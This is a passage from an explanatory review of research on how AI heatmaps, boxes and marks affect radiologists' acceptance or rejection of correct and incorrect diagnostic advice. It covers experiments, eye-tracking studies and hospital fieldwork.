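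The order of the sessions may have contributed to the halving. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the three conditions as sequential and lists the heatmaps last. If every radiologist followed that order, they saw the heatmaps on their third reading of each mammogram, after already seeing each wrong recommendation once. At least a month passed between sessions, so the readers may have forgotten individual mammograms, but they could still have learned that the AI was often off by one category. They might then have followed it less even without a heatmap.

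Altering the advice creates a further problem. Grad-CAM computes a heatmap from the network's own score, but the researchers changed the recommendation afterwards. Suppose the network rated a mass as suspicious and the researchers lowered the category to "probably benign". If the heatmap still came from the original rating, the reader would see strong colour over the mass next to a reassuring category, and the mismatch could reveal the error. When the network itself makes the error, this clue is absent because the map and the recommendation come from the same computation.

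It is also hard to see how an accurate heatmap could have helped so much with this kind of error. A one-category shift changes a lesion's suspicion rating but not its location, and a heatmap shows only location.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The odds of following wrong advice were 65 to 115 without a heatmap (a rate of 36.1%) and 32 to 148 with one (17.8%), an odds ratio of 0.38. The researchers' adjusted model gives an odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which would lower the rate from 36.1% to only 24%.

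Differences between readers or mammograms can't easily explain the gap. The same radiologists read the same mammograms in both conditions, and adjusting for such differences usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, not closer to it. The confidence interval is also surprisingly narrow. Its upper end is only 1.6 times its lower end, whereas 360 separate decisions would normally give a ratio of about 2.7. The model may have used more decisions than the 360 in the raw comparison, perhaps including those on unaltered recommendations.

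On the unaltered mammograms, accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with the AI and its heatmaps, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of the advice. Pesapane and colleagues treat the experiment as showing that bias can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it occurs, because half of the mammograms showed cancer and the error rate was far higher than that of a product in use.

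### More agreement with right and wrong scores

An experiment that used a model's own errors had a different outcome. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest radiographs showed a lung lesion. Seven of the radiographs did. One randomly chosen group saw an AI score for each image, and the other saw the same score and a heatmap. Each radiologist worked in only one condition, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from the other.

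The radiologists with heatmaps followed correct scores more often than those without (82.1% vs. 72.4%), but they overruled wrong scores less often (50.8% vs. 57.7%). This is the pattern of map B in the example above.

Overall, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was higher with heatmaps, at 83.8%, than without them, at 79.1%. Sensitivity was 90.4% in both groups, so all of the gain came from radiographs without a lesion. Specificity, calculated from these figures, rose from about 68% to 77%. Without a heatmap, many radiologists reported lesions on healthy images that the AI had correctly cleared. Seeing a heatmap may have reassured radiologists, correctly on most of these images, that there was nothing to find.

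The result for wrong scores depends on only five of the 50 images. The AI alone detected 71.4% of the lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, which works out to two missed lesions and three false alarms.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often radiologists overruled the false alarms. Both groups found an average of 6.3 of the seven lesions. The AI had flagged only five, so the radiologists must have found at least 1.3 of the two it missed. With heatmaps, they overruled 2.5 of the five wrong scores, so at most 1.2 of the three false alarms, or about 40%. Without heatmaps, the same calculation gives at most 52%. Three radiographs are too few to show that heatmaps made false alarms more convincing, but there is no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists recognize them.

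The overall gain also depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, 45 of the 50 scores were right, so a gain of 9.7 percentage points on those outweighed a loss of 6.9 points on the other five. If both effects stayed the same, the heatmap would lower the number of correct answers once the AI was right less than about 42% of the time. AI advice as a whole is rarely wrong that often, since most patients don't have the disease and the software correctly flags nothing. But sometimes fewer than 42% of the findings it flags are right, as in the earlier pneumothorax example, where 32% were. The heatmap's effects could be different for flagged findings alone, which Senoner and colleagues didn't analyze separately.

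In a parallel experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked pictures of circuit boards for defects. Here the heatmap helped whether the AI's score was right or wrong. Workers who had it followed 98.6% of the right scores, compared with 93.5% for workers without it, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 86.4%.

The difference probably comes from how easily a person can check the highlighted spot. Each worker saw a picture of a faultless board next to the one under inspection, and so could tell at a glance whether a component was missing. A radiologist has no comparable picture of the patient's chest without disease, although an older radiograph can sometimes serve as one.

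### Experiments that found little effect

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) gave readers a larger share of wrong advice. Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest radiographs by choosing from a list of 14 options. The diagnoses and heatmaps came from a real network, and the researchers chose images so that the network misdiagnosed a third of them. Each physician read three randomly chosen images in each condition.

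| What the physician saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiograph only | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with optional heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis with four example images | 69% | 27% |

The heatmap made almost no difference to either kind of case, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each physician saw on average one wrong diagnosis per condition, and the confidence interval for accuracy with a wrong diagnosis and a heatmap runs from 11% to 39%. Physicians also had to open the heatmap themselves, so the average includes any who never did.

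Physicians given a wrong AI diagnosis were right only 27% of the time, but they did no better on the same images when they saw the radiograph alone. Their low accuracy therefore reflects difficult images rather than severe automation bias. Dratsch's comparison of right and wrong suggestions has no results for readers without AI, so it can't separate these two explanations.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also found no clear benefit from heatmaps for reading mammograms in the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023). Radiologists were correct 78% of the time after a correct suggestion and incorrect 72% of the time after an incorrect one. Their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. Readers opened the heatmap frequently, often before looking at the suggestion, so lack of interest in it can't be the reason. They made little use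 of the numerical explanations.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest radiographs and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with image explanations.

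Jabbour's team also built deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Predictions from these models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations therefore recovered at most about a fifth of the loss, and the difference could have been due to chance. Unlike the altered categories in Milan, these wrong predictions came from the same models as their explanations, so clinicians could not be helped by an artificial mismatch between the two.

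Senoner and colleagues suggest that explanations of the ordinary model added only 1.5 points because participants had also seen explanations of biased models, which may have reduced their trust in all explanations. If so, a heatmap's effect depends on the other heatmaps a reader has seen, and an experiment in which the AI makes many errors may underestimate both the benefit and the harm of heatmaps.

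### Boxes and other annotations

Boxes prepared by experts look better than most computed heatmaps, so they are a useful test of how a convincing mark affects readers. A 2022 online experiment gave 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, advice from a fictitious AI assistant called ChestAId. Each physician read eight chest radiographs and saw the advice after opening each image. The advice was right for six radiographs and wrong for two. Some physicians saw it with boxes on the radiograph, and the others saw it with a typical example of the suggested disease from another patient.

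When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't establish whether boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right or examples reduced it. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, example images did slightly better than heatmaps, but those heatmaps came from a network and physicians saw four examples instead of one.

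The results for single radiographs suggest that the boxes helped physicians find abnormalities that are hard to see. When the advice correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of the physicians with boxes got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those with an example. Unlike a picture of another patient's fracture, a box can lead the reader to a thin crack. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was lower with boxes on four of the eight radiographs and higher on the other four.

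Physicians agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as "reliance without verification". Speed alone doesn't prove it, because a box can also shorten a proper check by showing the reader where to look. But physicians with boxes spent about 19 seconds on right advice and about 20 on wrong advice. If many of them had checked the boxes and found a problem, the wrong advice would probably have taken noticeably longer.

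Three radiologists had prepared both the boxes and the examples, and they drew tighter boxes when the assistant was supposed to be more confident. The marks on wrong advice therefore probably looked sensible, like marks from a model trained on radiologists' drawings. The experiment is less informative about Grad-CAM maps that spill over the edge of the chest.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared annotated advice with plain advice. Readers were most accurate when the advice was annotated and labelled as coming from an AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, internal and emergency medicine physicians improved significantly with annotations, whereas radiologists improved only slightly. All the advice was correct, so a reader who trusted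 every annotation would do at least as well as one who checked them all.

A later trial, which added wrong advice, came closest to the ideal design. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Everyone read each case in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were novices, and that the advice was right in 80% of the cases.

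Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved performance most on difficult cases with bleeding. Correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading without AI. Someone who is right 75% of the time without AI would then be right about 85% of the time. Only part of this gain comes from the annotations, because the prediction itself also helps. Participants didn't read significantly faster with correct annotated advice than without AI, which fits the idea that checking an annotation takes time.

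The team concluded that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. How far that holds elsewhere depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI makes 40 right and ten wrong predictions, a reader who rejects 15% of the right ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones makes six errors by rejecting correct advice and four by accepting wrong advice. If the AI were right only half the time, the same reader would make far more errors by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting correct advice. The gains with annotations also came when the advice was correct, so they don't establish that annotations helped anyone reject the fifth of predictions that were wrong.

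### A heatmap before the diagnosis

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the map from the advice by showing the map first. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. For each examination, they saw the plain images, then the heatmaps, and finally the AI's verdict of "pathology" or "no pathology" with its confidence as a percentage, and they gave their own answer after each step. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

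When the AI was right, accuracy stayed at 49.2% after the heatmap and rose to 62.6% after the verdict. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap, then to 57.5% after the verdict. So the heatmap didn't improve accuracy when the AI was right, and most of the small loss when it was wrong occurred before participants had read the verdict.

When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell more than that of qualified radiographers. The students went from 59.0% to 53.3% with the heatmap and then to 49.4% with the verdict, and the radiographers went from 68.6% to 65.5% and then to 64.3%. These changes are small compared with the variation between examinations. The clearest result was on examinations with an abnormality, where accuracy averaged over the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, a statistically significant drop, and then rose to 72.4% after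 the verdict.

A heatmap is hard to interpret without the AI's verdict. In this experiment, the colour marked the areas that influenced the AI's output, whether that was "pathology" or "no pathology", so participants could easily read evidence of a normal result as a sign of injury, or the reverse. Viewing conditions were also poor, since 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone. Participants always saw the heatmap before the verdict, so the experiment can't show what a heatmap adds when a radiologist already has the AI's finding on the screen.

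HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an August 2026 study in Nature Medicine, which suggests that it matters when clinicians see an explanation. They relied on the AI more if they saw one before forming their own opinion, and they resisted wrong advice best when they saw only the model's prediction. The study concerned AI explanations in general, so it is weaker evidence about heatmaps than the radiology experiments are.

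Asking readers to commit to their own reading before they see the AI's advice is sensible, but it may not be enough to protect them from wrong advice. In Milan, radiologists who had read the mammogram first followed wrong advice almost as often as those who saw the advice first. The ChestAId physicians also opened the radiograph before they saw any advice, and when the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of them reached the correct diagnosis.

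### Why the results differ

Four of these experiments tested the same kind of advice with and without a heatmap or similar image explanation. The table gives the result without the explanation first, then the result with it.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong advice | With wrong advice | With right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | Researchers altered 60 of 200 recommendations | Followed it: 36.1%, 17.8% | No comparison reported |
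| Senoner and colleagues | Model's own errors, 5 of 50 images | Overruled it: 57.7%, 50.8% | Followed it: 72.4%, 82.1% |
| Solomon and colleagues | Model's own errors, 4 of 12 images | Correct: 27%, 25% | Correct: 64%, 65% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Deliberately biased models | Change in accuracy: −11.3, −9.1 points | Change in accuracy: +2.9, +4.4 points |

Only the Milan experiment found that maps helped readers a lot when the advice was wrong, and only in that experiment did researchers change the advice after the AI had produced it. Where the wrong advice and the map came from the same model, the map helped little or slightly increased agreement with the advice. The Milan researchers altered the AI's categories but not its maps, and the resulting mismatch, together with a fixed order of conditions, could explain much of the difference. Repeating the experiment with the AI's own errors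 and a random order would show whether it does.

The readers and tasks also differ. The Milan readers were breast specialists working on mammograms, while most of the participants in Solomon's experiment weren't radiologists. Specialists may be better at recognising harmless tissue under a patch of colour. But Senoner's participants were all radiologists, with 13.5 years of experience on average, and they did not reject more wrong scores with a heatmap than without one.

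Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. When the only answers are "lesion" and "no lesion", a reader who rejects a wrong score is automatically right. With 14 possible diagnoses, a reader can recognize the AI's mistake and still choose another wrong answer. A heatmap in Solomon's experiment might therefore have helped some physicians reject a wrong diagnosis without raising their accuracy.

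How easily readers can check the advice probably matters more than whether it comes with an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five experiments outside medicine. People followed fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's mistake easier to see, and they relied on the AI less when they could earn more money for a correct answer. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

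This account fits the contrast between the factory and radiology tasks in Senoner's study. It also implies that results could change with the setting. The radiologists in that study spent about ten seconds on each image, and nobody's treatment depended on the answer. Radiologists in a hospital have more reason to check a mark but may have less time.

Repeated errors also change how readers respond. After three examinations with an AI that was right slightly more than half the time, the trust of students in Rainey's study fell from 4.1 to 3.4 on a 0-to-5 scale. Radiologists who use a product that seldom makes obvious errors may become less watchful than study participants who have just seen several.

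Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images with the help of example-based explanations, and some did worse with the explanations than without them. If heatmaps make some radiologists more critical of the AI and others more trusting, an experiment can show no overall effect.

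Chance is a plausible alternative to all these explanations because the experiments contain so few decisions on wrong advice. An experiment would need about 800 such decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rejections from 57.7% to 50.8%, even if the decisions were all independent. Senoner and colleagues had about 280 per group, all on the same five images. Pesapane and colleagues had 180 for each way of presenting the advice, and Solomon and colleagues had roughly 70.

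## Where readers look, and what they miss when the AI marks nothing

If the software marks the end of a rib as a nodule, the radiologist can enlarge that spot and see the mistake. If it misses a nodule, there is no mark to check, and the radiologist can catch the error only by searching the whole image as if there were no software.

To check every pneumothorax mark in the hypothetical set of 1,000 radiographs, a reader would inspect 140 of them, and about two thirds of those checks would expose a false alarm. The reader would have to search the other 860 to find the five missed cases, and would find no pneumothorax in 855. Because the AI is right about more than 99% of unmarked radiographs, readers can easily get into the habit of trusting them.

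### Ten readers and 60 mammograms

In July 2026 a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published an experiment in *Radiology* on both kinds of error. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*). Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The software had missed the cancer on 14 of the mammograms, marked normal tissue on 14 others and was right about the remaining 32.

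On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. On the 14 normal mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% (three mammograms cleared) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these normal mammograms, with three AI marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall when they read alone, and two did with the software.

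The readers did not necessarily inspect the false marks and reject them. They had wrongly recalled about 11 of these 14 women without any AI, so the marks could have led them to wrongly recall only a few more. A score of 35 also indicates fairly low suspicion, and readers who simply relied on the score would have cleared more women. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks, which doesn't sound like careful checking.

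The fixed order also makes it harder to tell whether the marks influenced readers. In both results, readers recalled fewer women in the second round, but a reader who had become more reluctant to recall anyone would have done the same without looking at the marks. Such a reader would have found fewer of the 26 cancers the software marked correctly, so results for those cancers would help to separate the two explanations.

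An older experiment makes it less likely that reading order alone explains the results for missed cancers. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two separate groups of readers, one with an earlier generation of detection software and one without, so nobody needed to read the mammograms twice for the comparison. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) report in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* that 46% of the readings without software identified the cancers that the software had missed, compared with 21% of the readings with it.

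The Nottingham researchers deliberately chose many cases the software got wrong. The drop in sensitivity applies only to cancers the software missed, which are a minority of all cancers. In the group's earlier test of Lunit's product, also on difficult cases, the software missed about one cancer in eight at the same threshold. If readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points for those cancers and stayed the same for the rest, they would miss four more cancers in every 100. To make up for that, their sensitivity for the cancers the software marked would have to rise by about 4.6 percentage points.

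### Did the readers look less?

Eye trackers record fixations, the pauses in which the gaze rests on one spot. On the missed cancers, the Nottingham readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over 25 seconds. AuntMinnie reports that fixations on these cancers also became shorter, but the team's abstract reports that change, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, for the normal mammograms with false marks.

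A 6% drop in the rate of fixations can hardly account for the loss of almost half the cancers that readers had found alone, and an average rate doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer. Pesapane therefore goes too far in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* by writing that the eye tracking "explained the mechanism" and that the readers' visual search contracted.

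Eye-tracking researchers distinguish three ways to miss a lesion. In a search error the reader never looks at it, in a recognition error they look too briefly to notice it, and in a decision error they look at it for some time but dismiss it. A missing AI mark could contribute to any of these. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* includes a clear example of a decision error, in which a physician correctly reported a cancer on a chest radiograph, then withdrew the finding because the software hadn't detected it.

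A larger study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, did find that radiologists looked at less of the breast when they had AI support. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without the AI system Transpara. With AI, the share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while the time spent looking at the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time barely changed.

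The AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, so the narrower search did no harm on average. The radiologists looked more at cancers the software had usually marked and less at tissue that was usually normal. This shift would be dangerous when the cancer was in the unmarked tissue, but the overall AUROC can't show how readers did on those cases. *Sharper Screening* (2025) reports that error rates were unchanged, so there is no sign that the narrower search led to more search errors overall.

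The radiologists didn't look at the lesion any sooner with the AI's marks. They first fixated on it after 3.4 seconds without AI and 3.8 seconds with it, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason may be that the marks did not appear at once. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) mentions a comparison of coverage before and after the readers switched them on.

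In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that the software alone had outperformed the radiologists who used it, and suggested they could have trusted it more. He was right about that set of mammograms, but on the Nottingham set, where the software was wrong about 28 of 60 cases, radiologists who trusted it more would have missed more cancers. A radiologist looking at one unmarked mammogram can't tell which of the two sets it resembles.

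### Boxes on chest radiographs

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest eye-tracking study to the reading of marked chest radiographs, but it is small. Three radiologists read 180 radiographs, 120 of which contained a nodule or mass. They believed the boxes marking suspected lesions came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity, but the researchers had chosen them. The correct boxes came from the VinDr-CXR annotations, and a radiologist had placed the false ones on features likely to be mistaken for lesions, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows.

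When the box was correct, readers reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image in total and looked over 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. This is the opposite of the narrower search in mammography. But all three readers saw the boxes in the first session and the plain radiographs at least two weeks later, so familiarity with the task may have made them faster and less thorough the second time.

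For 12 of the nodules, the researchers left out the box and added no false box elsewhere. Two radiologists found slightly more of these nodules in the session with boxes than when no radiograph had a box. The third found two with boxes and eight without. This reader was also the fastest, with a median of about five seconds per image when boxes were correct. The same reader agreed with the boxes, or with their absence, on nearly 95% of all radiographs.

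That reader doesn't seem to have failed because of a narrower search. In the supplementary gaze table of the 2025 preprint by Matsumoto and colleagues, the session headings are reversed compared with the main results. With the headings corrected, the reader's gaze covered 61.6% of the lungs on these radiographs in the session with boxes and 41.4% in the one without. The figures come from only eight radiographs, but they fit a reader who looked and then decided that an unmarked shadow was harmless.

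Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, studied the order in which readers looked at the parts of a radiograph. Six trainees and six experts read 50 radiographs before, with and after AI annotations. The researchers laid a 7 by 7 grid over each image, recorded the sequence of squares a reader looked at, and counted how many squares they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another. A reader who follows a fixed routine produces similar sequences.

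The trainees' sequences became less similar with AI and stayed that way after it was removed, while the experts' did not change significantly. This is concerning for training because a routine search is the main protection against missing abnormalities the AI doesn't mark. However, a less regular search isn't necessarily less accurate. Tiredness or boredom could also explain the change, since no group of trainees read the radiographs three times without AI.

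Bernstein and colleagues tested wrong AI advice on chest radiographs, with and without a box around the suspicious area. Five radiologists read 90 radiographs, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. The first session had no AI, and the next three included invented AI results. These results wrongly labelled four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". Only the last session included the box, which appeared on images labelled "abnormal".

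Without AI, the radiologists missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time. They missed them 33.0% of the time when the AI's result was only a word, and 20.7% when abnormal results also had boxes. The improvement is puzzling because these four cancers had no box in either session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the readers effort that they could spend on images without boxes. The box session was also everyone's fourth reading of the same radiographs, and the difference is two or three decisions out of 20. On the healthy patients, boxes lowered false alarms only from 86.0% to 80.5%, which could be chance.

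The table compares readers' decisions without AI and with marks. "Called abnormal" means that the reader recalled the woman, recommended a CT scan or reported a nodule.

| Readers | Missed by AI: found without AI | Missed by AI: found with AI | False mark: called abnormal without AI | False mark: called abnormal with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, median of ten | 71% | 39% | 79% | 61% |
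| Bernstein and colleagues, five radiologists | 97% | 79% | 51% | 81% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, first radiologist | 58% | 67% | 0% | 8% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, second radiologist | 67% | 17% | 42% | 83% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, third radiologist | 42% | 58% | 0% | 17% |

Missing marks did harm in both larger groups. False marks increased false alarms everywhere except in Nottingham, so the Nottingham experiment is not enough reason to treat them as harmless.

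### Why readers followed some false marks

A study of brain scans shows in more detail who follows a false mark. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Su Hwan Kim and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 MRI scans, ten of which had a false mark. Each radiologist read half of the scans with AI in the first session and the other half with AI in the second, so practice is less likely to explain the results than in the Nottingham study.

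Three of the readers had a year or less of experience with brain imaging. Without AI, they rated 63.3% of the falsely marked arteries as unremarkable, but only 23.3% when they could see the AI's marks. For the three most experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both with and without AI. Some of the beginners moved only from "certainly not present" to "likely not present", but the marks also led the beginners as a group to recommend a follow-up MRI more often, for 21 of the 30 false findings (ten for each reader) with AI and nine without.

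Like the Nottingham readers, these beginners had a place to inspect. But half of the false marks were on loops in a blood vessel, and the rest were on small branches or the funnel-shaped openings where those branches begin. Telling these from an aneurysm takes experience, and looking longer at the marked spot doesn't replace it. Readers can therefore check a marked finding only if they can recognise the harmless alternative.

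The readers' starting opinions also differed. The Nottingham readers already thought most of the falsely marked mammograms looked suspicious, so a mark with a low score could reassure them. The beginners had thought most of the falsely marked arteries were normal, and the marks gave them a new reason for doubt.

Kim and colleagues also encouraged readers to trust the software's marks. They first showed readers five examples in which the software was right, and told them to look at its marks before the original scan. This made the experiment a hard test for the beginners, although the experts withstood the same treatment. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, however, wrong suggestions also misled very experienced readers.

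Rejecting a mark can also seem riskier than following it. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Consistent with this, Bernstein found that, with no box on the image, false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5% when radiologists believed the AI result would not stay in the patient's file.

Many of Kim's readers assumed that the developer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they didn't worry much about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The experiment included no scans that could test this assumption.

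The Nottingham researchers advise vendors to set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They add that this shouldn't increase the number of marks, which is hard to achieve without changing the model. Lowering the display threshold from 10 to 5, for example, would show the mark on the 17 mm cancer that scored 7 in the group's earlier test, but it would also show marks on every other region scoring between 5 and 10. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, though mammograms with many marks may also be harder to read.

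## How radiologists use and judge AI marks in hospitals

Radiologists in a hospital can ignore an AI mark, open it late or compare it with older images, and they are responsible for the final report. In an experiment, researchers decide when readers see the mark. Researchers use fieldwork and software logs to study what radiologists do with marks in hospitals, and interviews and surveys to learn their opinions of them.

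### Three departments in one hospital

The most detailed fieldwork is in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a study of a large US teaching hospital given the pseudonym Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Three departments each used a different AI tool. In all three, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result.

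| Task | What the AI displayed | What radiologists could check it against | Did the AI regularly affect their final judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding lung nodules on CT | A circle at each suspected nodule | Thin slices through the whole lung, contrast settings, older scans | Yes |
| Finding breast cancer on mammograms | A star for a mass, a triangle for calcifications, a plus sign for both | Views from the side and from above, older mammograms, medical history | No |
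| Estimating bone age from a hand X-ray | No mark, only an age such as "6 years 4 months", already entered in the draft report | The same X-ray and a book of reference images | No |

The AI disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed. With both cancer tools, the most common disagreement was that the AI marked an area the radiologist hadn't flagged.

When this happened, the chest radiologists enlarged the area, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", their term for what experts do to relate an AI's claim to their own knowledge. The radiologists first tried to understand the result, then accepted it, overruled it or combined it with their own view.

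Dr T, for example, found three circles he hadn't expected. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Dr F looked at two unexpected marks and recognised normal bone that can resemble a nodule.

In both episodes the circle showed the radiologist where to look, and the radiologist could tell from the slices whether the spot was a nodule. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule ends abruptly. Dr V wondered how the tool could tell that one spot was a nodule and another wasn't. The circle didn't explain this, but a radiologist can check the slices without knowing why the software marked a spot.

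The breast radiologists each read images from over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each case. Dr C couldn't see why the tool had marked some calcifications and not others. "They all look identical to me," she said. Dr K had the same difficulty with marked tissue that looked just like normal tissue elsewhere in the image. For these two, the mark showed only that the tool had flagged something as suspicious, and when they looked closer, they saw what they had already judged to be normal. Most of the time, the breast radiologists checked a mark briefly and dismissed it.

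A quick dismissal can be well founded, although Lebovitz and colleagues regard this as a failure to engage with the AI. Dr Z ignored one mark because the same mass had been visible on a mammogram a couple of years earlier. Reviewers in the Norwegian study by Martiniussen and colleagues also used older mammograms to help them dismiss false marks. The Urbanside researchers had no long-term results for the patients, so they couldn't establish whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore their tool or whether the chest radiologists were right to follow theirs.

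The bone-age radiologists Dr D and Dr A did not know whether their software relied on the wrist bones, and a heatmap might have helped to show them. Dr D said that if it did, "we would maybe disagree with it". In another conversation, she described estimating one child's bone age at eight or nine years, while the software's estimate was closer to ten. She rechecked the same X-ray and reference book and found no reason to change her mind.

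Saliency maps were technically possible for this algorithm, but the hospital hadn't installed them. If a faithful map had shown strong colour over the wrist, Dr D would have had a reason to doubt the estimate. The map still wouldn't have shown how the software got from the wrist to an age in years and months.

Radiologists in the two cancer departments moved on quickly when the AI agreed with them. Dr W felt "very comfortable" reporting no nodules when the software had also found none. The radiologists questioned the AI's result when it differed from their own, so a scan with a nodule that both had missed would go unquestioned.

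### Checking a mark on a chest radiograph

Radiologists have less to check a mark against on a chest radiograph than on a CT scan. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* lists common causes of false-positive AI findings, including nipple shadows, shoulder blade shadows, and blood vessels seen end-on. A radiologist could recognize such a vessel by scrolling through a CT scan, but with a radiograph they need a side view or an older image.

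*Navigating the Spectrum* compared AI findings with radiologists' findings on chest radiographs in clinical settings, and notes that most such software analyses only the frontal view. The AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who worked with it. If each AI finding corresponds to at most one of theirs, the radiologists left out at least 41% of the AI's findings. The ratio doesn't show how many of the omitted findings were false, or whether a mark helped anyone recognise the false ones.

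Radiologists also use information that the software doesn't receive. *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024) examines the clinical use of two deep-learning detection tools and describes a gap between the standards built into the tools and those radiologists apply in daily work. A radiologist who rejects a mark because of information the software lacks may be right even if the marked area looks suspicious.

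### How often radiologists open a heatmap

Software logs cover far more cases than an observer can. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines the introduction of an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, at eight sites of a US hospital system. The data include 117,063 CT scans from before and after the tool was introduced, signed by 389 radiologists. When the tool detected a clot, it displayed an orange alert with a preview of the most important slice, overlaid with a heatmap.

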